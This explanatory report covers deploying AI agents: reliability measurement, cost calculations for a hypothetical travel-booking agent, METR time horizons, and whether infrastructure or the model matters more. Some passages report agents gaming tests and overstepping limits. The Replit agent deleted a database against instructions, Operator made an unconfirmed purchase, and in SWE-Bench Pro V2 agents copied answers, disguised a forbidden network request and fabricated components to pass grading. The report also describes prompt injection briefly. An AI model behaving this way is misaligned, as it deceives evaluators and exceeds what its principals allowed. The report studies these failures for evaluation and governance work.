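# Deploying AI agents that act on a user's behalf: infrastructure, governance and institutional trust

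## What an AI agent is and how it differs from a system that answers questions

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by repeatedly choosing its own next step, using tools to take it, and observing the result. The model is usually a large language model, a program trained on text to produce more text, and the same models drive chatbots such as ChatGPT. A chatbot's answer goes to a person, who decides what to do about it, whereas an agent's output goes to other software, which sends the email, edits the file or makes the payment. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents: twelve chat applications with tools attached, five agents that operate a web browser or a whole device, and thirteen platforms on which businesses build agents for their own work. Most of them came out, or gained their main agent features, in 2024 and 2025.

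Researchers and companies have not agreed on a definition of an AI agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two influential ones. OpenAI defines agents by the result, as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines them by whether the model directs its own process and tool use. Older definitions are much broader. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) quotes Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook, whose definition covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, and would therefore include a thermostat.

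Anthropic's criterion draws the distinction that matters most to someone deploying a system. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026) distinguishes a workflow, in which a programmer fixes the sequence of steps and the model fills in some of them, from an arrangement in which the programmer fixes only the conditions and the model chooses the sequence. A script that uses a language model to read a destination off a form and then buys the cheapest ticket is a workflow. Although it spends money, anyone who reads the code knows what it will do next. Many commercial systems combine the two, with an agent working inside one stage of a fixed process. Words like "chooses" and "plans" are shorthand for computation throughout and do not imply intentions.

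### The loop, and one booking

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes or needs a person's input. In its example of an expense claim, the system rejects a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent has no information about the cap, so it asks whether to fetch the expense policy before trying again.

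A hypothetical AI agent books work travel for a company's staff. It reads their mail and calendars and pays with a company card. It makes 5,000 bookings a month, each taking 20 steps, at an average fare of 400 euros. The monthly totals are 100,000 steps and 2 million euros.

In one possible run, an employee writes, "Book me a day return to Lisbon for Thursday's client meeting." The agent reads the request (step 1), then opens her calendar (2) and the invitation (3), which puts the meeting at two in the afternoon but gives no address. It searches her mail for the address (4) and reads the company's travel policy (5). It searches for flights (6), reads the results (7) and opens the fare for a ten o'clock departure (8), which costs 620 euros, more than the policy allows. The agent then searches for earlier departures (9), reads the results (10), opens a 400-euro fare for a flight at seven (11)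 and checks the calendar again (12), which shows an appointment at eight. Neither the calendar nor the policy shows whether the employee can move it, so the agent asks her (13), pauses until she replies, and reads her answer that she can (14). It enters her details (15), checks the times once more (16), pays (17), reads the confirmation page (18), adds the trip to her calendar (19) and sends her the booking reference (20).

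Most of these steps only gather information, but the payment at step 17 buys an airline ticket that somebody must then use, change or cancel.

The employee could have put nearly the same request as a question:

| | As a question | As a delegated task |
|---|---|---|
| What she writes | "Which flights would get me to Lisbon in time for Thursday's meeting?" | "Book me a day return to Lisbon for Thursday's client meeting." |
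| What she gets | A few lines of text | A ticket, a charge of 400 euros, a calendar entry |
| What the system must reach | A flight search, perhaps her calendar | Mail, calendar, booking site, company card |
| If it picks the wrong Thursday | She can notice before she buys | The company has already paid |

The same model may sit behind both columns, and it may make the same mistake about the date.

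### Model, harness, tools and environment

Anthropic divides an agent into four components and treats each as both a source of capability and a place for oversight.

The model supplies the language and reasoning and proposes the next step. It produces only text, so when an agent "uses a tool", the model has written a short structured request with the tool's name and the details, such as a flight search with two cities and a date. The developer controls the model through training, and whoever builds the agent chooses which model to use. Anthropic trains its models on ambiguous situations and rewards pausing over assuming. It reports that Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt only slightly more. These are the company's own figures, and they do not show whether Claude paused at the right moments.

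The harness is the software and instructions around the model. It assembles what the model sees, reads the model's request, checks it against the rules, passes it to the tool if permitted, and returns the result to the model for the next round. Each step is a point of control. Liu observes that a harness with no limit on rounds permits endless loops, and one with no permission check lets destructive actions through. In the booking agent, a rule in the harness can block any fare above the policy limit, whatever the model proposes. Some writers call this layer "scaffolding"; the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also includes the tools in it.

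Tools are the services an agent can call, which in this example are a mailbox, a calendar, a flight search and a card payment. Without them the model could describe a booking but not make one. The deployer decides which tools to connect and what each may do. For example, the mail tool might be allowed to read messages but not delete them. The environment is where the agent runs and the files, networks and accounts it can reach from there. An agent on a laptop inside a company network can reach different data than the same agent on a private phone, and the stakes are different too.

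Anthropic concludes that an agent's behaviour depends on all four working together, and that a well-trained model can still be exploited through a badly configured harness, an overly permissive tool or an exposed environment. Anthropic sells models, so it has some interest in saying that safety does not depend on the model alone. But Liu, who compared a range of open and closed systems, describes much the same structure in eight finer layers, only one of which is the model.

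### The parties

The developer trains the model, and the deployer puts an agent built on it to use. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. A counterparty is anyone else the agent deals with, such as an airline, a shop or another agent. In the example, the company is both deployer and principal, since it runs the agent and pays for the tickets, and the employee makes her request on the company's behalf. With a shopping assistant on a website, the customer is the principal and the firm that runs the assistant is the deployer.

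The developer and the deployer are also often different firms. Staufer and colleagues found that almost all of the 30 agents they studied rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. A separate platform may also supply the harness. They write that on such platforms, the business that deploys an agent cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves, and the platform cannot foresee every setting in which businesses will use it.

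### What changes when a system acts

Staufer and colleagues write that chatbots mostly cause harm when a person acts on what they produce, whereas agents can cause harm directly. The employee who asks a chatbot for flights has to read the answer before she can use it, so she checks it without meaning to. If she delegates the booking to an agent, she first sees the result at step 20, three steps after the payment.

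Errors also accumulate. A wrong date at step 3 spoils the flight search, the policy check and the payment, even if the agent performs each of them correctly. In *The Perils of Agency* (2026), an interview study with people who build agent products, 19 of 35 participants said agents worsen the known inaccuracy of generative models because errors compound over many steps without a person in between. This figure reflects builders' concerns rather than a measured failure rate.

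A short request leaves details unspecified, and an agent fills them in by acting. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (2025) describes a user who asks an agent to "organize my files" and finds that it has deleted what it classed as duplicates and rebuilt the folders. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this the specification-execution gap, the difference between what the principal meant by an instruction and how the agent interpreted it when it ran. A chatbot can also misread a request, but the result is text, which has no further effect unless someone acts on it.

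An agent reads emails and web pages as it works, and a stranger can plant text in them that steers it, an attack known as prompt injection. The company has given the booking agent a card and access to mailboxes, so anyone who steers the agent can spend the company's money and read its mail.

Some agents keep information from one session to the next. Anthropic worries that an agent might learn of a confidential decision while helping one department and mention it while helping another. For example, an agent that has booked trips to the same small town for three directors has, in effect, a record of a negotiation that other staff are not supposed to know about.

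Speed makes agents harder to supervise. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists, as a separate risk factor, agents acting faster and at greater scale than human reviewers can scrutinise. If agents take 100,000 steps a month, reviewing each one for half a minute would take more than 800 hours, roughly the monthly working time of five people.

According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), agents are often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same models running as chatbots. A deployer therefore cannot assume that a chatbot's good safety results will hold for an agent built on the same model.

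### Degrees of agency

Agency is a matter of degree, so systems don't divide neatly into two classes. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade it along four dimensions, each from 0 to 5. Autonomy ranges from acting only as the principal dictates to performing all tasks without oversight. Efficacy combines how much a system can change in its environment with how consequential that environment is. Goal complexity rises from a single direct aim, through goals that the system must break into many parts and balance against each other, to goals it generates itself. Generality is the breadth of tasks it can handle.

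| | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The car has more autonomy than either language model but less generality, which is a good reason not to rank all agents on a single scale. The differences between the two language models can't be attributed to tools alone, because the underlying models differ too. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do argue, however, that the same model can have very different profiles depending on its tools and environment. Their efficacy scale fits a booking agent badly, because a card payment made by software belongs to none of its three categories: simulated environments, environments where every effect passes through a person, and physical environments.

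The people who build an agent partly decide how much autonomy it has. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The booking agent could run at any of these levels with the same model and tools. If the employee does the booking and asks the agent for suggestions, she is an operator. In the run above she was a consultant, because the agent led and asked for her preference. She would be an approver if it asked her only to approve fares above a set limit, and an observer if it asked her nothing.

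Users do not always know which of these roles they are in. Staufer and colleagues point out that a single chat window can produce anything from passive answers to autonomous actions on the web, so people may not foresee which requests will have real consequences. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they had to take over, and some hesitated to give instructions because they could not tell how far the agent would go.

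### Infrastructure, governance and institutional trust

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines agent infrastructure as technical systems and shared protocols outside the agent that shape how it deals with others and what effects it has. The paper lists three functions for this infrastructure, which are attributing actions to an agent or the people behind it, shaping the agent's interactions, and detecting and remedying harm. It compares agent infrastructure to traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras, which change the road rather than the driver, as training does. For the booking agent, infrastructure would include a way for the airline to verify which company the agent is buying for and a way to reverse the purchase.

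Governance means the rules, roles and checks by which people decide what an agent may do, find out whether it complies, and assign responsibility when it does not. It includes a firm's internal rules, such as the travel policy, and laws such as the EU's AI Act, which requires stronger safeguards for riskier systems. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel list issues that governance must address for agents in particular, including who is liable for an agent's actions, how to monitor and audit those actions, and which ones to permit.

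Institutional trust means relying on a system because accountable bodies, such as banks, courts, auditors, regulators and insurers, stand behind it and can put things right. It does not require a good opinion of the system itself. For example, a traveller buys a ticket from an unfamiliar airline because the card issuer may refund the charge and a court can enforce the contract. Chan and colleagues suggest that counterparties could likewise be more willing to deal with an agent tied to a legal person, because they would have someone to turn to if harm occurred.

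The claim to test is that reliable agents depend more on infrastructure and institutional trust than on the underlying model. Reliability here means doing a task consistently, under varied conditions, with failures that are predictable and limited in severity. Liu defends a related claim, that a modest model in a well-designed harness can be more dependable than a leading model in a poor one. The two claims are easily confused, but Chan and colleagues count the scaffolding around a model as part of the agent, so the harness falls outside their definition of infrastructure. An experiment in which a better harness makes up for a weak model would be evidence against the model mattering most, but it would not show whether shared protocols, banks or courts matter.

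## Deciding which tasks to hand over and measuring how reliably they are done

Whether a company should hand a task to an agent depends on how often the agent gets it wrong and how much harm its mistakes would do. The company can estimate both before giving the agent access to real accounts, by listing what could go wrong with each action the task involves and testing the agent on the task. It can then compare the expected harm with the benefit.

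### The actions in a task

For each action, the deployer asks how bad the worst outcome would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether anyone would notice. For the booking agent, the answers might look like this:

| Action | Worst plausible outcome | Can anyone undo it? | Would anyone notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail and calendars | Confidential details end up in a form or message | No | Probably not |
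| Search for flights | The agent misses a better flight | Yes, until it pays | Rarely |
| Enter the traveller's details | The ticket carries the wrong name | Often, for a fee | At the airport, if not before |
| Pay by company card | The company buys the wrong ticket | Depends on the fare | When someone checks the ticket or the card statement |
| Send the booking reference | A stranger receives it | No | Perhaps not |

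The payment is the expensive step, but somebody will notice a wrong ticket when they try to use it, while a leaked plan may never be discovered and can't be made secret again. The company could also hand over only part of the task, letting the agent search and fill in forms while the employee makes the payment.

Some agents have already failed at steps like these. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites Replit's coding agent, which deleted a production database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation. The paper also describes two hypothetical file-management agents that each succeed 80% of the time. The success rate alone wouldn't show a deployer that one misnames folders when it fails, while the other permanently deletes shared documents.

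### How small error rates add up

Suppose the booking agent gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the other steps. The chance that it gets all 20 steps right is 0.99 to the power of 20, or 82%, so about 910 of the 5,000 bookings a month are faulty. At 99.9% per step, 98% of bookings go right and about 100 a month are faulty.

The independence assumption fails in several ways. Agents correct some of their own mistakes. In the Lisbon example, the agent checked the times again just before paying. If such checks caught half of all errors, the 910 faulty bookings would fall to about 480. Some errors also cause others. At 99% per step, the agent gets 1,000 of its 100,000 monthly steps wrong. If each wrong date spoils four later steps in the same booking, those 1,000 errors affect only about 200 bookings.

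Later steps may also be harder than earlier ones. Rabanser and colleagues describe how Microsoft's Bing chatbot invented facts and turned hostile in long conversations, after which Microsoft limited their length. Short tests would underestimate the error rate of a system like that. Multiplying per-step rates therefore gives only a first estimate, and a deployer should also measure reliability on complete bookings.

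### Average success and success every time

An average success rate does not show whether an agent succeeds on the same tasks each time. Researchers use pass^k for the probability that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks in a test. Pass@k is much more lenient because it counts a task as solved if at least one of the k attempts succeeds.

Two booking agents can both succeed 90% of the time but differ in pass^5, the chance of succeeding on all five attempts at the same task, averaged across tasks. The first agent has a 90% chance on every booking, so its pass^5 is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59%. The second always fails on trips involving two airlines, which make up a tenth of bookings, and always succeeds on the rest, so its pass^5 is 90%. The company can give two-airline trips to a person and let the second agent handle the other bookings. With the first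 agent, the company doesn't know which bookings to check, because each is equally likely to fail.

Real agents show a mixture of the two patterns. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the agent succeeded half the time on each task in the mixed third, its average success rate would be 50% and its pass^5 about 34%. An agent with an even chance on every task would have the same average but a pass^5 of only 3%.

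Inconsistency can be a problem even when each mistake does little harm. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that approves the same refund request in three out of five attempts. Two customers in identical circumstances could then get different answers, which exposes the airline to complaints and perhaps legal claims.

### How many test runs are enough

If the agent completes n test bookings without a fault, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. An agent with a true failure rate of p would have a (1 − p)^n chance of completing all n bookings without a fault. Setting this chance equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

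A hundred runs without a failure support only the claim that fewer than 3% of bookings fail, or fewer than 150 a month. To show a failure rate below 0.1%, or five bookings a month, the company needs about 3,000 runs without a failure. If one run fails, it needs about 4,700 runs in total.

This calculation holds only if the test runs are independent and resemble the real workload. Booking the same Lisbon trip fifty times provides little evidence about whether the agent can book a trip to Osaka. The evidence also goes out of date, since a change to an airline's website can make every booking attempt there fail.

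General test scores are a poor substitute for testing on the task itself. Epoch AI, a research institute, tried six models on its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee, including the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). In *New Paper*, a post about an earlier draft of their study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan advise deployers to build internal tests from their own data. The travel company could replay last year's requests with payment switched off and compare the results with what its staff booked.

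Reliability is much easier to measure when an agent's task is narrow. In classical engineering, reliability is the probability of operating without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues consider that definition unusable for AI agents in general, because nobody has specified what counts as a failure, which tasks will arise or what the conditions are. A company that only lets an agent book travel can specify all three reasonably well.

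### Expected loss against benefit

The expected loss is the probability of a failure multiplied by its cost. Assume that a faulty booking costs the company the full average fare of 400 euros, and that the agent saves 15 minutes of staff time per booking, worth 15 euros. The staff time saved is worth 75,000 euros a month.

| Success per step | Faulty bookings a month | Expected loss | Saving | Net result |
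|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | about 910 | 364,000 euros | 75,000 euros | −289,000 euros |
| 99.9% | about 100 | 40,000 euros | 75,000 euros | +35,000 euros |

The company breaks even when 3.75% of bookings fail, since 3.75% of 400 euros is 15 euros. Breaking even requires a success rate of about 99.8% per step, so an agent that rarely fails at any one step can still lose the company money.

The 400 euros could be too high, because some tickets are refundable, or too low, because a missed meeting may cost far more than the fare. People make booking errors too, so the agent should be compared with the present arrangement. If staff who book for themselves get 1% of bookings wrong, the company already loses 20,000 euros a month, and the agent would break even at a failure rate of 4.75%. The company must also pay to run the agent and check its work, which lowers the break-even rate.

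### What reliability tests have found

Rabanser and colleagues made the most detailed attempt so far to measure reliability separately from average success. They tested 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest include GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so the results do not cover the GPT-6 generation.

Rabanser and colleagues used two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which require web browsing, working with files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, including refunds and booking changes. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26.

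Each agent attempted each task five times under identical conditions. The researchers then rephrased the instructions in five ways, made tools fail with 20% probability, and changed the format of data and tool interfaces. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was. Another model, GPT-4o, checked the records of the runs for broken rules.

The study drew four dimensions of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields, and measured them with twelve metrics. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The last column gives the lowest and highest scores on the study's online results page, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, as of November 2026.

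| Dimension | Metric | What earns a high score | Range over 15 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | The same result on repeated attempts | 0.55–0.87 |
| | Mix of actions | The same kinds of action each time | 0.77–0.90 |
| | Order of actions | The same sequence each time | 0.58–0.78 |
| | Resources | Similar cost and time each time | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy holds when tools fail | 0.81–1.00 |
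| | Environment | Accuracy holds when formats change | 0.82–1.00 |
| | Prompt | Accuracy holds under rephrased instructions | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence matches the success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| | Discrimination | More confidence on successes than on failures (chance gives 0.5) | 0.54–0.75 |
| | Brier score | Small squared gap between confidence and result | 0.43–0.84 |
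| Safety | Compliance | Few tasks with a broken rule | 0.67–0.99 |
| | Harm severity | Mild violations when they occur | 0.39–0.88 |

Outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. Five successes out of five score 1, four out of five score 0.36, and an even split scores 0. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the metric means little unless read together with accuracy. One agent on the tracker completes only 16.7% of tasks but has an outcome consistency of 0.80. An earlier version mistakenly gave zero to every task with mixed results, so the 30–75% range in the authors' post is out of date.

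Rabanser and colleagues calculate overall reliability as the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. They leave out safety because an average could hide rare catastrophic failures. Across the 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but overall reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. The researchers conclude that reliability improved only slightly over two years of rapid gains in capability, with moderate progress on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

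The choice of model also matters in the same figures. The six most accurate agents on the tracker are also the six most reliable. The link is weaker among less accurate agents, where one with 27.6% accuracy scores 0.76 for reliability and one with 52.8% scores 0.73. The scoring method may explain part of the small overall gain, because weak agents that fail consistently start with high consistency scores.

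Some dimensions improved more than others. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task.

Most agents handled failed tools and changed formats well. Rewording the instruction caused more trouble, especially on GAIA, where a slightly different reading can lead to a completely different web search. The booking agent's users will phrase their requests differently, so its tests should include varied wording.

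Agents' calibration has clearly improved, but their discrimination has improved less. An agent may correctly estimate that it succeeds on 80% of tasks without being able to identify the 20% it gets wrong. On τ-bench, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed even a modest ability to identify their failures. A deployer therefore cannot rely on an agent's stated confidence to decide which cases to send to a person.

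Recent models broke fewer rules. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund, a concern for anyone building an agent that makes payments. Rabanser and colleagues describe the severity scores as generally high, meaning that most violations were mild to moderate. But an agent whose violations were all of medium severity would score 0.50, and ten of the 15 agents on Princeton's tracker score that or less.

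The study covers only two sets of tasks and uses one harness for each, and a different harness might change the results. The safety scores rely on another model's judgment. The researchers set most models to their least random setting, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent. They did not test deliberate attacks. Some agents had found GAIA's answers online or in a file they could access, so the researchers blocked access to both for the final version.

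Attempting each of the 26 usable airline tasks five times gives 130 runs. Even if an agent passed every run, and the runs were fully independent, the result would support only the claim that its failure rate is below 2.3%, which is equivalent to fewer than 115 failures in the 5,000 monthly bookings.

One objection to this approach is that sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a model that never fails but point out that current agents are far from that. In their post, they estimate that high-stakes work without supervision needs between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy before it stops mattering how the agent fails. They also concede that slower progress in reliability is not necessarily slow. A straight-line projection of their early results would reach perfect reliability in three years, although they expect each tenfold cut in failures to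 be about as hard as the last.

### METR's time horizons

METR measures an agent's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete. It times human experts on software tasks, runs an agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time the humans took. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and its 80% horizon is defined the same way. Both horizons refer to how long the tasks take human experts, not how long the agent can work alone.

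The two horizons are far apart. The figures below come from METR's original task suite. The forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relays those for OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and the last row is from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min |
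| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min |

From o3 to Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than tripled, while the 80% horizon grew by about a third. METR finds the two trends very similar over the longer run, and three models are too few to show otherwise. Booking a trip takes a person less time than any of these 80% horizons, but even if the horizons applied to travel as well as software, an 80% success rate would mean 1,000 faulty bookings a month.

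METR warned in May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. A time horizon is the task length at which an agent's success rate falls to half, and estimating it requires enough tasks on which the agent often fails. If an agent completes most of the longest tasks, METR has to extrapolate beyond the data. The choice of tasks also affects the estimates for older models. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 of them on a larger suite, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% although the model had not changed.

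The newest figures date from November 2026, when METR published an update with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in its full title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

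The update also included tasks that call for judgment, such as designing new evaluations for AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the horizons overstate what agents achieve in real work. He points to OpenAI's internal tasks, where the 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. METR itself warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that agents do worse on messier ones.

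METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. A deployer that needs 99.9% success on a particular task will not find a general measurement of that reliability and has to make its own.

### The case against full autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should stop short of full autonomy, the highest of five levels defined by how much of a program the model controls. At the first level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between branches of the program. At the third, it selects tools and their inputs, and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code beyond limits set in advance.

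Mitchell and colleagues examine how benefits and risks change across 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and security, as people give up control. Helpfulness and efficiency may increase, but so do the risks to privacy, security and safety. They see a distinct change at the highest level of autonomy, where an agent writes its own code and can create breaches that no developer foresaw. At lower levels, developers control which code the agent can use and can, for example, block contact with third parties. They find no clear benefit that would justify the highest level, and recommend agents that people keep some control over.

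In 1980, computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and found the error.

Supporters of full autonomy reply that such systems could make up for human error and irrationality, or help us understand human intelligence. Others expect artificial general intelligence to be fully autonomous, bring large economic gains, and help with problems like climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control over any such system too. This only partly answers the argument about human error, because a person who can overrule a system can also overrule it wrongly.

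The paper also lists possible harms without estimating how likely or how large they are, so it cannot show that the risks outweigh the benefits for a given task. Its definition of full autonomy leaves out some agents that can do serious harm. The booking agent is one level below full autonomy because it uses only the tools its deployer has connected, but it can still lose the company hundreds of thousands of euros a month.

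Rabanser and colleagues take the more conditional position that an agent needs to be more reliable the more autonomy it has. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant when a person reviews its work, but unacceptable when nobody does. In high-stakes settings, this requirement can come close to a ban, because showing 99.999% success would take about 300,000 runs without a failure, or five years of the company's bookings. The argument for keeping a person in control is therefore strongest where a single failure would be grave, since a deployer can rarely collect enough evidence there to justify removing that person.

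### Signs of a bad choice

An agent can perform well on average and still have rare, severe failures. Suppose that in one booking out of 10,000 the agent reveals a confidential trip, at a cost of 500,000 euros. This adds 50 euros to the expected cost of every booking, more than three times the 15 euros the agent saves. At 5,000 bookings a month, the company should expect one such leak every two months, yet there is a 74% chance that 3,000 test runs would include none. Because ordinary testing will probably miss such failures, the deployer has to find them by going through the list of actions.

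A task is also a poor candidate if nobody can tell whether the agent did it well. A wrong date on a ticket is easy to spot, but a poor choice of supplier may look fine for a year. When failures are this hard to see, the deployer can't count them, so the failure rate in the calculation is a guess.

Checking an agent's work can also use up the time it saves. If an employee needs ten minutes to verify a booking that would have taken her fifteen to make, she loses two thirds of the saving. She might skip the check because the last fifty bookings were fine, but then any errors go through.

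## How much depends on the model and how much on what surrounds it

When an agent fails too often, its deployer can switch to a better model or change the infrastructure around the model, which consists of the harness, the limits on the agent's environment, and the outside systems that trace, block or reverse its actions. The claim that infrastructure matters more than the model could mean that it does more to increase task success, to prevent harmful acts, or to limit the damage when one happens.

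The booking agent shows why these need separate answers. At 99% success per step, its faulty bookings cost the company 364,000 euros a month. A better model that halves the number of faulty bookings would cut the loss to 182,000 euros, and so would an agreement with airlines to refund half the fare on every faulty booking. Both together would leave a loss of 91,000 euros, still more than the 75,000 euros the agent saves. This calculation omits harm that a refund can't undo, such as an employee missing her meeting or a confidential trip being leaked.

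### The argument for infrastructure

Chan and colleagues accept that training and prompting make agents more useful and safer. But they argue that some things cannot be achieved by working on a single agent, and that each of their three functions of infrastructure provides one of them.

The first is attribution. An airline can't tell from an agent's good behaviour which company is responsible for it or who would pay if the booking went wrong. The agent could name its owner, but a fraudulent agent could give the same name. The airline needs evidence it can check independently, such as a link to a legal identity or a certificate from someone who has examined the agent.

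Shaping interactions takes at least two parties. A developer can train its own agent to follow a protocol, but the websites and other agents it deals with have to follow the same protocol, and the developer doesn't control them. Detecting and remedying harm also depends on others. If the agent pays for the wrong ticket, only the airline or the card issuer can return the money.

Infrastructure can also reinforce training. Browsers warn users about websites that lack encryption, which gives website owners a reason to add it. Chan and colleagues suggest that counterparties could likewise avoid agents that lack certain safeguards, which would give developers a commercial reason to build those safeguards in.

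Chan and colleagues catalogue proposals for agent infrastructure and report no experiments. They are frank about how infrastructure fails. TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites, often without checking their privacy policies, and research found that sites with the seal were less trustworthy than sites without it. In 2008, a Pakistani internet provider tried to block YouTube within Pakistan and accidentally took it down worldwide, because the protocol that routes internet traffic doesn't verify the routes that providers announce. Adoption of a verifiable version has been slow. Many of the proposals for agents also need wide adoption before they work, although a single deployer can benefit from a system for stopping its own agent or undoing its actions. Chan and colleagues describe infrastructure as a platform for policies and norms, and say it is not a complete solution.

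In *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay published on AI Snake Oil, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, in tools such as email scanners and lists of malicious addresses. They give the example of a phishing email that asks its recipient to open a link before a deadline, as many honest emails do. The email is malicious because of the page behind the link, which the model writing the email does not have access to, so a model could refuse all phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

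Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is mostly about people who misuse models. They think the argument also applies to accidents and prompt injection, "though less strongly", and most of the booking agent's errors are accidents. An agent that reads mail and calendars also has much more context than the chatbots of 2024, though a stranger can plant false information in that context. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the essay, objects to ruling out either level and argues that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system or its deployment. The two positions are closer than the titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor don't consider work on models useless. Neither text measures how much each level contributes.

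### The argument for the model

Nobody who sets a limit on an agent foresees every way around it, and a more capable model can find more of them. On this view, a model that stays within its task without being forced to is worth more than another limit.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repairs a widely used test that asks coding agents to fix faults in real software. The real fixes are public, and one leading model had copied solutions from the code-sharing site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When the researchers blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks.

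The researchers then cut off all network access except the connection to the model. In one run an agent disguised a forbidden request as permitted traffic, and the network blocked it. Some agents that couldn't download a software component fabricated one. The fakes passed when the grading program ran in the agent's workspace, but failed when the researchers graded the same work in a clean copy. Grading in a clean copy doesn't catch a fake that the agent includes in the work it submits, so the researchers also audit the submissions.

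Every barrier stopped the route it was built to stop, but agents found other routes. This supports the first part of the argument better than the second. The agents that fabricated components included both Claude Opus 5, which solved 99.4% of the tasks, and Inkling, one of the weakest models in the study.

### Which adds more task success

Results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that agents must work out without instructions, show how much the harness can matter. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the same model on the same day in September 2026, 62.7% in the standard harness that ARC Prize uses to compare models and 99.9% in a harness that uses features designed by OpenAI. In the standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's features preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

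Any model can fail if its harness discards information it needs. If the booking agent read the travel policy at step 5 but its harness dropped the policy before the payment at step 17, even an excellent model might buy the 620-euro fare.

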